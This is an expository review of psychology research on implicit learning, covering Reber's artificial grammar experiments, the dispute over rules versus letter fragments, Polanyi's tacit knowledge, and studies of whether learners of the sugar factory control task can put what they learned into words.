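# Implicit Learning of Complex Patterns That People Cannot Put into Words

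## What it means to learn a pattern without being able to state it

Native speakers of a language follow many grammatical rules that they could not list. An English speaker says "the big red box", notices that "the red big box" is odd, and can usually give no reason except that it sounds wrong. Psychologists use the term implicit learning for cases where a person picks up a regularity without intending to and cannot fully report it afterwards. Since the 1960s, experimenters have tried to produce it in the laboratory with strings of letters, sequences of lights, simulated factories and other arbitrary material. They have argued for nearly as long about whether participants are as unaware of the pattern as they appear.

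Language is the standard example partly because people can learn it in two different ways. The psychologist Zoltan Dienes notes in *Conscious versus unconscious learning of structure* (2012) that children master the main constructions of their native language by about the age of five without knowing that there is a grammar to learn, while adults learning a second language may spend a lot of time memorising rules. An adult learner can recite which German prepositions take the dative and still use the wrong case in conversation, while a native speaker who has never heard the word "dative" uses the right one.

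The knowledge behind the English speaker's adjectives is tacit, meaning it guides what a person does although the person cannot state it. A person can state explicit knowledge and use it on purpose. Dienes and Berry (1997), in *Implicit learning*, give the example of algebra, where someone who has solved a problem can usually describe the steps and name the rules. Most skills involve both kinds of knowledge. A driving instructor, for example, can tell a pupil to brake before the bend but not exactly how hard to press.

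Much of what people learn in the experiments is covariation, a regular tendency of two or more features to occur or change together. Everyone can say that dark clouds and rain covary, but other covariations are hard to notice even in plain view. For example, suppose one list contains four-digit numbers with exactly one 3, and another contains four-digit numbers with no 3. If the remaining digits are chosen at random from the nine that are not 3, about 31 per cent of the numbers with a 3 have a repeated digit, compared with about 54 per cent of the numbers without a 3, because the 3 leaves only three places where a repeat can occur. A person could work through pages of the first list, feel afterwards that 7757 looked out of place, and never connect the feeling with the digit 3.

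Other regularities occur in sequences of events. The order of such a regularity is the number of earlier events a person must combine to predict the next one. Cleeremans, Destrebecqz and Boyer (1998), in *Implicit learning*, describe an experiment in which Saffran and colleagues exposed children and adults to an unbroken stream of syllables, such as "bupadapatubitutibu". The stream consisted of made-up words such as "bupada" and "patubi", and each syllable predicted the next more reliably within a word than across a word boundary. A listener needs only the current syllable to make this prediction, so the regularity is first-order. The listeners later recognised the words at above-chance rates.

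Three lamps in a row that repeatedly light up in the order left, middle, right, middle follow a second-order regularity, meaning that predicting the next lamp can require knowing the last two. After the middle lamp, left and right are equally frequent, but left then middle always leads to right, and right then middle always leads to left. Anyone can put this pattern into words because the light sweeps back and forth, but a pattern with more lamps and no visible shape to the movement is much harder to describe.

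### How the experiments work

Nearly every experiment in the field has the three parts that Cleeremans and colleagues describe. People first encounter material that follows rules while doing some other task with it, such as memorising it. The experimenter then measures whether they have learned anything, usually from how well they sort new items or how fast they respond. Finally, an awareness test measures whether they know what they have learned.

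A 1990 study by McGeorge and Burton, described by Perruchet (2008) in *Implicit Learning*, gives a simple example. The experimenters had people do arithmetic on four-digit numbers without mentioning that every number contained one 3. They then showed ten pairs of numbers, said that one number in each pair had appeared earlier, and asked people to find it. All the numbers were actually new, and half of them contained a 3. People chose the numbers with a 3 more often than chance would predict, yet they could report nothing relevant about that digit. McGeorge and Burton inferred that people had learned the rule unconsciously.

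The three tasks researchers have used most follow the same plan. In artificial grammar learning, which Arthur Reber introduced in 1967, people memorise strings of letters generated by a small set of made-up rules, judge whether new strings obey the rules, and then try to describe the rules. In sequence learning, they press a key for each position at which a target appears on a screen, and they respond faster to a patterned sequence than to a random one. In control tasks, they may run a simulated sugar factory, changing the number of workers to try to bring the output to a target level and hold it there. An equation they never see links the number of workers to the output. People typically learn to control the factory well but cannot describe its rules precisely in a questionnaire afterwards.

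Good performance in any of these tasks shows only that a person has learned something. Someone who noticed the 3 during the arithmetic without mentioning it would also have picked the right numbers. The claim that people "cannot say" what they learned therefore depends on their doing badly in the awareness test. This is a problem because people can do badly for reasons unrelated to unconscious knowledge. They may hold back an answer because they are unsure of it or think it too trivial to mention, or they may have forgotten it by the time they are asked. The experimenter may also have asked about the wrong thing.

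McGeorge and Burton seem to have asked about the wrong thing, at least in part. Wright and Burton returned to the task in 1995 and noticed that the digit 3 covaried with repeated digits. They found that some of the above-chance choices came from people who rejected numbers with a repeated digit. These people had no knowledge of the 3 to report, but they might well have been able to answer a question about repeats.

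Researchers also disagree about who bears the burden of proof, which affects how much they conclude from a failed awareness test. Dienes and Berry observe that some treat any piece of knowledge as conscious until someone proves otherwise. Reber argued instead that unconscious learning should be the starting assumption for humans, because reflective consciousness arrived late in evolution and other animals learn without it. Dienes and Berry answer that evolution could just as well have made the products of the older learning system conscious in humans. Evolutionary history therefore cannot settle the question. The answer depends on the quality of the tests, and the criteria for a fair awareness test have become a research subject of their own.

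### Four meanings of "implicit"

Some of the disagreement is about what "implicit learning" means. Cleeremans and colleagues mention a review that lists eleven definitions. Writers on the subject often fail to distinguish four conditions that can occur separately: people did not intend to learn, did not notice that they had learned, cannot state the pattern, or cannot use it on purpose.

Intention concerns how learning comes about. Experimenters keep people from trying to find the pattern by giving them another task, and Perruchet notes that some researchers define implicit learning solely by this lack of intention. But accidental learning often produces explicit knowledge. Most people can name the colour of a neighbour's front door without having set out to memorise it. *Simultaneous Acquisition of Words and Syntax* (2018) describes evidence from language learning research that incidental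 exposure does not always produce implicit knowledge, and that instructions to search for patterns do not always produce explicit knowledge. The people who run the sugar factory try hard to master it but still cannot describe how it works. Lack of intention is also different from lack of attention. In a 1991 experiment by Dienes, Broadbent and Berry, people who had to produce random numbers while studying letter strings were less accurate when they later judged new strings.

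People may also fail to notice that they have learned anything at all. Many participants are surprised when the experimenter tells them that the material had a structure, and some describe their answers as guesses even though they score better than chance. A native speaker, by contrast, knows that "the red big box" is wrong but not why. Dienes separates the two cases by distinguishing judgement knowledge from structural knowledge. Judgement knowledge is the knowledge that an item fits the pattern, for instance that the string MTTVX is grammatical. Structural knowledge is whatever makes that judgement possible, for instance the knowledge that a string can start with M or that X can follow V. A person may be sure of the judgement and have no idea of the structure. Rebuschat (2015), in *Introduction*, connects this with the ordinary sense of intuition, in which people know that they have learned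 something but not what it is.

The inability to state a pattern comes in degrees. The psychologist David Shanks does not accept that unconscious knowledge exists, but when he did a standard implicit learning task himself, he found that putting his knowledge into words only moments later took a "Herculean effort" and yielded very little. Dienes and Berry explain such experiences by suggesting that what a person learns in these tasks may consist of many small, uncertain pieces, and that retrieving them all without prompting is hard. If so, failing to state the knowledge does not necessarily mean that it cannot be put into words.

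Experimenters test whether people can use a pattern on purpose by asking them to go against it, for example by continuing a sequence in a way that breaks the rules. People with explicit knowledge of the rules can do this, but Fu, Dienes and Fu found that people who said they were guessing followed the rules no more often when told to follow them than when told to break them. In other experiments, however, people who had learned two artificial grammars could choose which one to apply while believing they were guessing. Dienes concludes that control over knowledge does not prove that the knowledge is conscious, but that a lack of control, when nobody is hurrying the person, is a good sign that it is unconscious.

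The most neutral definition of implicit learning requires only that people learn without intending to and find the result hard to express. Dienes and Berry give this definition, and Cleeremans and colleagues give it in almost the same words. It leaves open whether people know that they have learned and whether they can control how they use that knowledge. Reber originally used the term in a stronger sense, in which people are also unaware of the knowledge they have acquired. A sceptic can accept the neutral definition, agree that implicit learning happens every day, and still deny that any of it is unconscious.

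### Polanyi on tacit knowledge

Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy, wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell." He had already made the point in *Tacit Knowing* (1962) with the example of a cyclist, who may have no idea how he keeps his balance, or a completely wrong idea, and can still ride. *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (1966) gives the correct rule. To recover from a lean of angle *a* at speed *v*, the rider must steer into a curve on the side of the lean, and the curve's radius *r* should be proportional to *v*²/*a*. At twice the speed, the same lean requires a curve with four times the radius. Nobody needs to know this formula to learn to ride or to keep riding.

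Polanyi explained such cases by distinguishing what we rely on from what we attend to. We recognise a familiar face among a million others by relying on its features, but we attend to the person, so we usually cannot tell which features we relied on. He called awareness of what we rely on subsidiary and awareness of what we attend to focal. Moving attention to the particulars can spoil a performance. For example, a pianist who concentrates on his fingers may be unable to go on playing.

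Polanyi granted that a scientist with a camera could discover exactly which movements the cyclist makes. He thought this was irrelevant, because the cyclist knew how to make the movements before anyone had studied them. Whether knowledge is tacit depends on who has it and when. Polanyi also distinguished tacit knowledge from unconscious knowledge. In his example, a downhill skier vividly senses himself steering his whole body but cannot name the principles that keep him upright. At the other extreme, Hefferline and his collaborators had shown that people can learn to silence an unpleasant noise with a muscle twitch too slight for them to feel.

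The laboratory result Polanyi relied on most dates from 1949. Lazarus and McCleary briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. People soon showed signs of expecting the shock when one of those syllables appeared, but when questioned they failed to identify the syllables. The experiment already had the three-part form of exposure, a sign of learning and a failed report, and it met with the same kind of doubt. Charles Eriksen questioned the result in 1956, though Polanyi read Eriksen's 1960 survey of the field as accepting it.

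The cyclist and the familiar face make it hard to deny that people act on regularities they cannot state. They are less useful on the question that divides psychologists, because nobody controlled what the cyclist learned from or asked him a series of well-chosen questions. Polanyi also noticed that tacit knowledge can pass from one person to another without either of them stating it, which the early laboratory tasks left out. University students learn in practical classes to identify diseases, rocks and plants, though their teachers cannot put into words all that the students have to look for. Each student must discover the rest by his own effort, and in Polanyi's words he "knows it then in his turn but cannot tell it".

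An AI model may compute and use a property that nobody has a word for, called a model concept. People who see enough of the model's judgements might learn to recognise the property themselves, as a medical student learns at the bedside, but be unable to examine what they had learned. That would matter for researchers who hope to extract new knowledge from models, because people would find it hard to check whether a concept they could not describe was sound or safe to act on.

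## Artificial grammars and the dispute over rules and fragments, 1967–1996

Nobody can say exactly which experiences taught Polanyi's cyclist to steer. Arthur Reber's experiments avoid that difficulty because the experimenter writes the rules and chooses every example, and so knows what there was to learn. Psychologists then argued for decades about how much of it people had learned. Reber thought they had unconsciously absorbed the rules themselves, while his critics thought they had picked up fragments (pairs and triples of neighbouring letters) and were largely aware of them.

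### How a grammar makes strings

Reber used finite-state grammars. A grammar of this kind is a small network of points, called states, with arrows running between them. Each arrow carries a letter. To make a string, one begins at the start, follows any arrow, writes down its letter, and carries on until the network allows a stop. The best-known example comes from a 1978 paper by Reber and Rhianon Allen. So many researchers reused it that Redington and Chater (1996), in *Transfer in Artificial Grammar Learning*, call it the standard grammar. It uses the letters M, R, T, V and X:

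| State | Letter | Leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Start | M | state 1 |
| Start | V | state 2 |
| 1 | T | state 1 again |
| 1 | V | state 3 |
| 2 | X | state 1 or state 4 |
| 3 | R | state 2 |
| 3 | T | the end |
| 4 | R | state 4 again |
| 4 | M | the end |

A string may also stop on reaching state 3 or state 4. MTTV is grammatical: M leads to state 1, each T returns there, and V leads to state 3, where the string can stop. VXVRXVT passes through states 2, 1, 3, 2, 1 and 3 before its last T ends it. MXVT is ungrammatical because only T and V can follow an opening M. The network allows just 41 of the 19,500 possible strings of three to six letters made from the same five letters.

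The same letter can lead to different states. An opening V leads to state 2, where the next letter must be X. Any later V leads to state 3, where the next letter may be R or T but never X. A person who knows only which letters can follow which will therefore accept some ungrammatical strings, such as MVXV, in which every pair of adjacent letters occurs in some grammatical string.

### Reber's experiments

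Reber published two experiments in 1967, using a grammar of this kind with different letters. In one, students memorised strings in sets of four. Those whose strings came from the grammar improved more from set to set than those whose strings were random, so something about the structure was helping them. The other experiment was the first version of the memorise-then-classify task. Reber told students that there were rules only after they had finished memorising. They then classified new strings correctly about 79 per cent of the time, when guessing would have given 50, but could not state the rules. Scores in later versions of the task are usually lower, and Dienes, Broadbent and Berry (1991), in *Implicit and Explicit Knowledge Bases in Artificial Grammar Learning*, put the typical figure at about 65 per cent.

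In 1976 Reber reported that looking for the rules could impair learning. He told some people that the strings had a structure and encouraged them to look for it, and told others only to memorise the strings. The rule-seekers memorised the strings more slowly and classified new ones less accurately. Reber argued that the grammar was too complicated to work out by deliberate reasoning, so people who tried ended up with wrong rules. This suggested that there are two ways of learning and that the unintentional one is better suited to complex material. The harm has been hard to reproduce. When Perruchet and Pacteau (1990) repeated the comparison with the 1978 grammar in *Synthetic Grammar Learning*, people whose instructions diverted them from the rules scored 63.3 per cent and people who looked for rules scored 60.2 per cent, a difference that chance could easily produce.

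By 1989, Reber was arguing in a long review that people who study grammatical strings acquire an unconscious representation of the grammar itself. He described this knowledge as "deep, abstract, and representative of the structure" in the material. A critic can object that people may be conscious of what they learned, or that what they learned may be much simpler than the grammar.

Reber's own laboratory had supplied some evidence for the simpler view. Reber and Lewis in 1977, and Reber and Allen in 1978, had noted that much of what their participants could put into words concerned which letter pairs were allowed.

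### Marking the letters

In *A case of syntactical learning and judgment*, Dulany, Carlson and Dewey (1984) asked people for much less than a description of the rules. Fifty undergraduates studied strings from the 1978 grammar, some with instructions to look for rules and some without, and 15 others served as untrained controls. People judged whether each test string was grammatical and underlined the part that made it right or crossed out the part that made it wrong.

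Dulany and his colleagues treated each person's marks as a list of small rules. Someone who crossed out the X in MXVT was taken to believe that an X there was a mistake. The researchers tested how well these rules predicted the person's judgements and found nothing significant left for unconscious knowledge to explain. Many of the rules were wrong in some cases, which fits the fact that people classify imperfectly. On this account, people have a loose collection of conscious, partly reliable "microrules" that overlaps with the grammar, but never the grammar itself.

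Reber, Allen and Regan criticised the method in 1985. A natural worry is that a person with only a vague feeling that a string is wrong still has to mark something, and may choose a letter only after making the judgement. Dulany, Carlson and Dewey rejected the criticism in *On Consciousness in Syntactic Learning and Judgment* (1985), stressing that their test measured awareness at the moment of judgement and did not rely on recall. This helps with the concern that people forget their reasons, but less with the concern that they invent them afterwards.

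Perruchet and Pacteau pointed out that the marks are also ambiguous about what knowledge led people to make them. Someone who crosses out the T in MVRTR may think that T is never allowed, that it cannot come fourth, that it cannot come next to last, or that the pair RT or TR is forbidden.

### Learning from pairs alone

Perruchet and Pacteau proposed that most of the knowledge consists of pairs of letters. Suppose a person has seen two of the three strings traced above, MTTV and VXVRXVT, and remembers only their pairs: MT, TT and TV from the first, and VX, XV, VR, RX and VT from the second. The third string, MXVT, contains the familiar pairs XV and VT, but also MX, which is in neither of the other strings. The person therefore correctly rejects MXVT without any idea of states or arrows.

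This often works because the 1978 grammar produces only 14 of the 25 ordered pairs that five letters can form, so an illegal string is likely to contain one of the other 11. In the test list that Dulany and colleagues had used, a person who knew all the legal pairs and the legal first letters could classify every string correctly except VRRRM.

Perruchet and Pacteau tested the idea by showing some people only pairs of letters. Two groups of students spent ten minutes on the 20 study strings from the 1984 experiment, while a third spent ten minutes on a list of 51 pairs cut from those strings. The researchers matched the frequencies, so XV made up 6 of the 82 pairs in the strings and 4 of the 51 in the list. The pairs group could not have worked out how the grammar joined one part of a string to the next.

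The pairs group did worse overall, with 57.2 per cent correct. But 16 of the 100 test items were ungrammatical because they began with an illegal letter, and a list of isolated pairs doesn't show which letters can come first. On the other 84 items, the pairs group scored 61.0 per cent and the people who had studied whole strings scored 59.3 per cent, not a reliable difference. Excluding the 16 items is reasonable if the aim is to see whether pairs can replace rules. However, the string group's advantage on those items shows that people who study strings learn something besides pairs, even if only how strings begin.

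The people who saw whole strings might have learned some of the grammar and reached the same score that way. Perruchet and Pacteau therefore wrote test strings to separate knowledge of pairs from knowledge of rules. Half of the illegal strings, such as MXVT, contained an impossible pair. The other half, such as MVXV, contained only possible pairs, with one in the wrong place. Each person's score was the percentage of illegal strings they rejected minus the percentage of legal strings they wrongly rejected, so that guessing gives zero.

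People scored 19.6 when the illegal strings contained an impossible pair of letters and 7.0 when they contained a possible pair in the wrong place. Control groups, who had studied strings with the letters in scrambled order, scored close to zero on both. People who had learned the whole grammar should catch a misplaced pair about as easily as an impossible one, so the gap is good evidence that they learned fragments. They also knew a little about position, since the score of 7.0 was reliably above the controls' score. Most of this knowledge seems to have concerned the opening pair, where they scored 14.0, compared with 5.5 elsewhere.

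Perruchet and Pacteau also tested whether people were conscious of the pairs. After studying the strings, 58 more students saw all 25 possible pairs and rated each from 1, certain that it had not appeared, to 6, certain that it had. The average rating was about 4.4 for old pairs and 3.3 for new ones. Perruchet and Pacteau then used these ratings to simulate the grammar test, rejecting any string that contained a pair the person did not recognise. With the misleading first letters again left out, the simulated score on the standard test was 18.9, compared with 17.2 for the people who had actually taken it.

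A good match of this kind shows that conscious knowledge of pairs could produce the usual performance. Perruchet, Gallego and Pacteau (1992) acknowledged in *A Reinterpretation of Some Earlier Evidence for Abstractiveness of Implicitly Acquired Knowledge* that it does not show that people relied on this knowledge. The conclusion also depends on the ratings reflecting conscious knowledge, but a person might rate XV highly because it feels familiar, without remembering seeing it.

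In the experiments Dienes reported in his doctoral work, *Implicit Concept Formation* (1990), people who had learned a grammar said which letters could come next in a string, starting with no letters shown and then seeing one more at a time. They could do this, and those who did it well also classified strings well. Their free descriptions of how they had classified were poor and unrelated to their performance on either test. If conscious knowledge means what a person can volunteer, this was implicit learning, but asking about a particular place in the string drew out much of the knowledge.

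### What counts as abstract

Some of the disagreement about rules came from the word "abstract", for which Redington and Chater distinguish three meanings. The first is abstraction from a letter's appearance, as when a person recognizes M whatever its size or typeface. The second is abstraction from individual strings, as when a person notices over many strings that MT is common. Both sides accept that people can do these, and learning the fragments that the critics describe requires both. The dispute concerns the third, knowledge that does not depend on particular letters, such as knowing that a string can open with one letter, repeat a second, and close with a third.

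This distinction explains why better training did not settle the dispute. Mathews argued that people learn richer and more abstract knowledge when the grammar is more complex and they study it for longer. In *Implicit acquisition of abstract knowledge about artificial grammar*, Perruchet and Pacteau (1991) replied that these learners had mainly learned more letter pairs and triples, and gained a better sense of where they occur. Knowing more fragments is useful, but that knowledge is still tied to particular letters.

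Computer models made the distinction between rules and fragments even less clear. Dienes tested several networks that learn to predict each letter of a string from the other letters, adjusting their connections after each error, and compared which strings were hard for the networks and which were hard for people. One class of network passed all his tests. He suggested that these networks could be regarded as abstracting representative but incomplete rules, even though nothing in them is written as a rule. By this standard, someone who knows enough of the right fragments partly knows the grammar.

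In his 1989 review, Reber relied on two findings that he thought memory for fragments could not explain. One came from a 1977 experiment in which Reber and Lewis had people study 15 of the 43 strings that a grammar could make, then unscramble the other 28 into grammatical strings. If people had simply remembered pairs of letters, the common pairs in their answers should have been the common pairs in the strings they had studied. But the frequencies of pairs in their answers had a correlation of only 0.04 with those in the studied strings, compared with 0.72 for all 43 strings. People seemed to have learned something about the grammar beyond the pairs they had studied.

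Perruchet and colleagues found a simpler explanation. People solving an anagram can use only the letters they are given, so even someone who knows that VV is common cannot write it without two Vs. The letters came from the 28 unstudied strings, which make up most of the full set. Their letter-pair frequencies therefore correlate at 0.949 with those of the full set, but at only 0.234 with those of the studied strings. The test was bound to pull people's answers towards the full set. The researchers confirmed this by giving one group a list of the 78 separate letter pairs from the studied strings. Those people could not have inferred the grammar, yet their answers also matched the full set better than they matched the studied strings.

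### Changing the letters

Reber's other finding was harder to explain away. In 1969 he reported that people who had memorised strings in one set of letters could still classify test strings better than chance when the grammar stayed the same but the letters changed, with every M replaced by a C, for example, and every X by a P. The new strings contained none of the old letter pairs. Reber concluded that people had learned the structure separately from the letters, and he later argued that no other view of mental representation could account for the result.

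Later researchers found that people could also transfer what they had learned from heard letters to seen letters, from colours to the names of colours, and from sounds to letters. Some of these cases are easy to explain. As Perruchet notes, anyone who hears the letters V, X, M, T and R in that order will recognise them in print, whether or not the sequence follows a grammar. Transfer to new letters is a real test because no existing association links the old letter to the new one.

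Redington and Chater put typical scores after a change of letters at between 55 and 60 per cent. Scores this close to 50 per cent may not show that training helped, because untrained people can also score above 50, and few of the experimenters had tested an untrained group. Dulany and colleagues' untrained group scored 56 per cent in an experiment with no change of letters. Dulany later suspected that one grammatical string, MTV, had looked right because it was also the name of a television channel. Redington and Chater found untrained people scoring 57 per cent, and Dienes has seen them score 60. Untrained people can learn during the test, because they know that half of the strings are grammatical and the odd ones begin to stand out.

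An untrained control group is a poor baseline. *The use of control groups in artificial grammar learning* reports that untrained people have response biases that trained people do not share, and that people who have studied scrambled strings have fewer of these biases. A small difference between trained and untrained groups, in either direction, may therefore mean little. After reviewing the few well-controlled studies, Redington and Chater judged that transfer to new letters was probably real but small.

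A real effect of that size does not require much knowledge. Redington and Chater describe a simple strategy, proposed by Shanks and St. John, of rejecting any string that begins with a doubled letter. No string in the standard grammar begins this way, even after the letters are changed, but four of the 25 illegal test strings do. A person who rejects those four and accepts everything else gets 29 of the 50 strings right, or 58 per cent.

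Lee Brooks had proposed in 1978 that people store whole strings during training, extract nothing from them, and accept a new string if it resembles a stored one. His account extends to strings with changed letters through analogy. In an example from Perruchet and colleagues, a person who has memorised CVC and then sees DJD may notice the likeness. Reber would say the person had already stored the rule "one letter between two identical letters", whereas Brooks would say the person stored only CVC and noticed the likeness on seeing DJD. Both accounts predict the same answer, so the test cannot distinguish them.

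Brooks's account has had mixed support when the letters stay the same. Vokey and Brooks found in 1992 that people were more likely to accept strings that differed by one letter from a string they had studied, and also more likely to accept grammatical strings. Knowlton and Squire repeated the design in 1994 with similar and dissimilar strings that contained equally common pairs and triples of letters, and the effect of similarity disappeared. Other researchers have since found new evidence for the effect. Redington and Chater note that the 1994 study did not test changed letters, so memory for whole strings could still matter when the letters change.

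Redington and Chater showed that fragments are enough for transfer to new letters. They built simple models that store only the pairs and triples from the training strings and abstract only when the new strings arrive. Suppose a person knows the old pairs and the old first letters and now meets BDDC. If B stands for M, D for T and C for V, the string becomes MTTV, in which every pair is familiar. No substitution works for a string that begins BB, because the old strings began only with M or V, and neither MM nor VV ever occurred. The learner therefore needs no letter-free rule in memory before the test. The models transferred far better than people do, which leaves open what prevents people from doing as well.

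People may also do the matching deliberately. Looking for a correspondence is the obvious thing to do once an experimenter has told them that the strings follow rules and that the letters have changed. Mathews and colleagues found better transfer after instructions to search for rules, and equally good transfer among people who had learned only from another participant's verbal instructions. In a 1997 study by Rebecca Gómez, only people with enough explicit knowledge of the rules transferred to new letters. This is awkward for Reber's theory, on which transfer should be the best evidence of unconscious knowledge.

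Deliberate reasoning cannot fully explain transfer, since infants show it too. Gary Marcus and colleagues reported in 1999 that seven-month-olds who had heard three-syllable sentences such as "gatiti" and "linana" listened longer to "wofewo" than to "wofefe", though every test syllable was new. Marcus concluded that they had learned a rule like those of algebra. McClelland and Plaut replied that the infants needed only to notice whether neighbouring syllables were the same or different. In both "gatiti" and "wofefe", the first two syllables differ and the last two match. According to Perruchet, coding repetitions is enough to explain the adult results with grammars. Knowledge of repetitions is abstract in the disputed sense, since it does not depend on particular syllables, but it falls well short of a grammar.

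Knowlton and Squire (1996) held that people learn both rules and fragments. Their patients with amnesia classified strings about as well as healthy people but could recall far fewer of the fragments. The patients could also still classify strings when the letters changed. This is a serious difficulty for the view that people classify by consciously recalling pairs of letters, but less of one for the view that they learned pairs, because a patient may find XV familiar without being able to recall it. Perruchet's reply to the general argument for rules is that experimenters who rule out the simple fragments can never be sure they have ruled out every other regularity people might use. He adds that the two sides are not on an equal footing, because everyone accepts that people learn statistical regularities and the only question is whether they also need rules.

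### Measuring learning by speed

Almost all of this evidence comes from a test in which people are told that there are rules and then make a decision about them. The test itself may prompt people to reason. Reaction times, the usual measure in sequence learning, avoid this problem, and researchers can use them to study grammars without telling participants there is a pattern.

Jenkins, Leung and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing processing-based measures of implicit statistical learning*, tried this three times. In their first experiment, 28 adults saw six nonsense words in three columns on a screen. They heard a sequence of three words, one from each column, and clicked on each word as soon as they heard it. The first word determined the last, so a sequence beginning with "bek" ended with "jat", while the middle word could be any of 24. Towards the end, a block of 24 trials broke the rule.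 People who had learned the rule should have been quicker to click on the last word than on the first, and should have slowed down when the rule was broken.

The second experiment replaced the nonsense words with the names of familiar objects. The third used abstract shapes and also tested a version in which the predictive item came immediately before the predicted one. Christiansen and colleagues in 2009 and Misyak and colleagues in 2010 had reported success with similar tasks, but the researchers found little evidence of learning in any of their experiments and concluded that their tasks did not measure this kind of learning effectively.

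These failures do not bear directly on Reber's result. Participants did not memorise letter strings, and in most of the conditions they had to connect two items separated by an unrelated one, which people generally find harder than connecting neighbours. It is also easy to miss a small effect with a group of 28. But if people pick up the structure of whatever they attend to, without needing to think about it, such a simple dependency should have affected their speed, and in these three experiments it hardly did.

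## How much learners could pass on in words, 1984–2014

Jenkins and her colleagues measured speed so that they would not have to ask anyone about the pattern. Other researchers asked people who had become good at a task to explain it, then tested how useful the explanations were.

### The sugar factory

Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, ran three experiments with simulated systems, one of them the sugar factory. On each turn the manager could hire between 100 and 1,200 workers. Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995), in *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge*, give the hidden equation:

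new output = 2 × workforce − previous output

The workforce is counted in hundreds of workers and output in thousands of tons, and the program keeps output between 1,000 and 12,000 tons. If the factory made 6,000 tons and the manager hires 700 workers, the next output is 2 × 7 − 6 = 8, or 8,000 tons. The table gives the next output, in tons, for some other cases.

| Previous output | 600 workers | 700 workers | 800 workers | 900 workers | 1,000 workers |
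|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 9,000 | 11,000 | 12,000 | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| 6,000 | 6,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| 9,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 | 7,000 | 9,000 | 11,000 |
| 12,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 | 8,000 |

The same 900 workers make 12,000 tons after a poor turn and 6,000 after a very good one. A manager who starts at 6,000 tons and keeps 700 workers gets 8,000, then 6,000, then 8,000 again. The program also moves the output up or down by 1,000 tons at random on about two-thirds of turns.

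The manager can hit the target by adding it to the previous output, both in thousands of tons, halving the sum, and hiring that many hundred workers. To get 9,000 tons after 5,000, for example, the manager would hire 700. This rule is easy to follow but hard to discover, because it means hiring more workers after high output.

In another version of the task, the equation governed a "computer person". People chose adjectives describing how friendly they were being, and tried to make the computer person "very friendly" and keep it that way.

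People got better at both tasks with practice, but practice did not help them answer written questions about how the systems worked. When Berry and Broadbent asked them to write down how they had done it, many left the page blank and protested that they were "unable to put it into words". Others wrote that they had raised and lowered the workforce to change the sugar level. Verbal instruction helped people answer more questions correctly but did not improve their control of the system. Instruction did improve control when people also had to talk aloud as they worked, but talking aloud without instruction had no effect. People seemed able to use an explanation only if something made them apply it to each decision.

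The people who controlled the factory best tended to answer the fewest questions correctly. Broadbent and his colleagues took this as evidence for two modes of learning, a deliberate one that people can describe and a passive one that builds up information about what goes with what. The negative relationship suggested that the two modes might interfere with each other.

Buchner and colleagues found a less dramatic explanation. A typical question was what would happen if a manager with 600 workers and an output of 6,000 tons changed the workforce to 900. The questions sampled from all 144 possible combinations of previous output and new workforce. Someone who keeps hitting the target sees only a few of these combinations, while a poor manager sees more of them, including more of those in the questionnaire.

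To test this, they had 38 students in Bonn run the factory for two blocks of 30 turns. The students met about 20 different combinations per block on average, and those who hit the target more often met fewer. The more combinations students had met, the more questions they answered correctly. The researchers pointed out that the pattern should not hold for everyone, because a person who learns nothing will do badly at both hitting the target and answering questions, and a person who works out the equation will do well at both.

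The students did know something about the system. On average, they answered five of the 12 questions correctly. The researchers accepted answers one step away from the correct one, so random guessing would have scored about three at most.

Other studies suggest that much of what people learn is which choices worked before. Dienes and Berry describe a 1989 experiment in which Marescaux and colleagues asked people how many workers to hire in particular situations. People did better when the situations came from their own earlier turns and the target was the one they had practised. When they had made the right choice in a situation before, they repeated it 57 per cent of the time. Dienes and Fahey (1995) found that people did no better than chance in new situations. People with this kind of knowledge have no general principle to report, so their failure to state one does not show that they know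 one unconsciously.

How easy the connection is to see also matters. In 1988 Berry and Broadbent simplified the computer person so that its reply was the user's friendliness plus a constant and a little noise. In one version the reply depended on what the user had just done, and in the other on what the user had done one turn earlier. Advice to work out how the replies related to their behaviour helped people in the immediate version but made them perform worse in the delayed one. People could answer questions about the immediate version but had trouble with questions about the delayed one.

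### Teaching a partner

A questionnaire may miss what learners know, so the teach-aloud method lets them choose what to say. The learner stops at intervals to give complete instructions for the task, and a partner who has never practised it tries to follow them. If the partner does as well as the learner, the instructions contained what the learner knew, but if the partner does no better than an untrained person, they contained nothing useful.

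Stanley and colleagues used the method with the factory and the computer person in 1989. Learners gave instructions after every block of ten turns. Some learners improved suddenly, but the instructions they gave at that point were no more useful than before. Only instructions given about 40 turns after the improvement helped a partner. Dienes and Berry conclude that people were using their knowledge well before they could explain it. The learners may instead have had a hunch and waited until they were sure of it before recommending it. In either case, some of the knowledge did become reportable.

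McGeorge and Burton, also in 1989, tested people's stated methods without using a partner. Where they could, they turned each person's methods into a computer procedure, ran it on the task, and compared its performance with the person's own. Only about a third of people had described a method that did at least as well as they had.

In experiments that Berry published in 1991, watching somebody else control the factory or interact with the original computer person did not improve people's own performance later. Watching did help with the simpler version of the person, whose reply followed directly from the user's last move.

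Also in 1989, Mathews and colleagues applied the teach-aloud method to an artificial grammar that could generate 177 strings. *THIYOS* (Druhan and Mathews, 1989) describes the procedure. On each trial, learners saw five strings and tried to pick the one that obeyed the grammar. The other four had one, two, three and four wrong letters. The experimenters then showed learners the right answer. They did 200 trials a week for three weeks and recorded instructions for their partners after every ten trials. The partners chose from the same strings, using the latest instructions, but were not told whether they were right.

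The researchers counted the wrong letters in the chosen strings, so lower scores were better. Random choice would give about 20 wrong letters per block of ten. Partners did much better than that, and their scores improved gradually across the blocks, as the learners' did. But the partners always did worse than the learners who had taught them, so the instructions conveyed much of the knowledge but not all of it.

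The gap is hard to interpret because nobody corrected partners when they misunderstood an instruction, and because they had to apply another person's rules without having seen the examples behind them. Dienes, Broadbent and Berry avoided both problems in their 1991 study by applying people's stated rules mechanically. After studying grammatical strings for ten minutes, people classified 63 per cent of new strings correctly, but the rules they wrote down afterwards would have scored only 53 per cent. Since guessing gives 50 per cent, the rules accounted for 3 of the 13 points by which people beat chance. These people had much less practice than Mathews's learners, and no reason to put what they had learned into words until the end.

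### What the instructions left out

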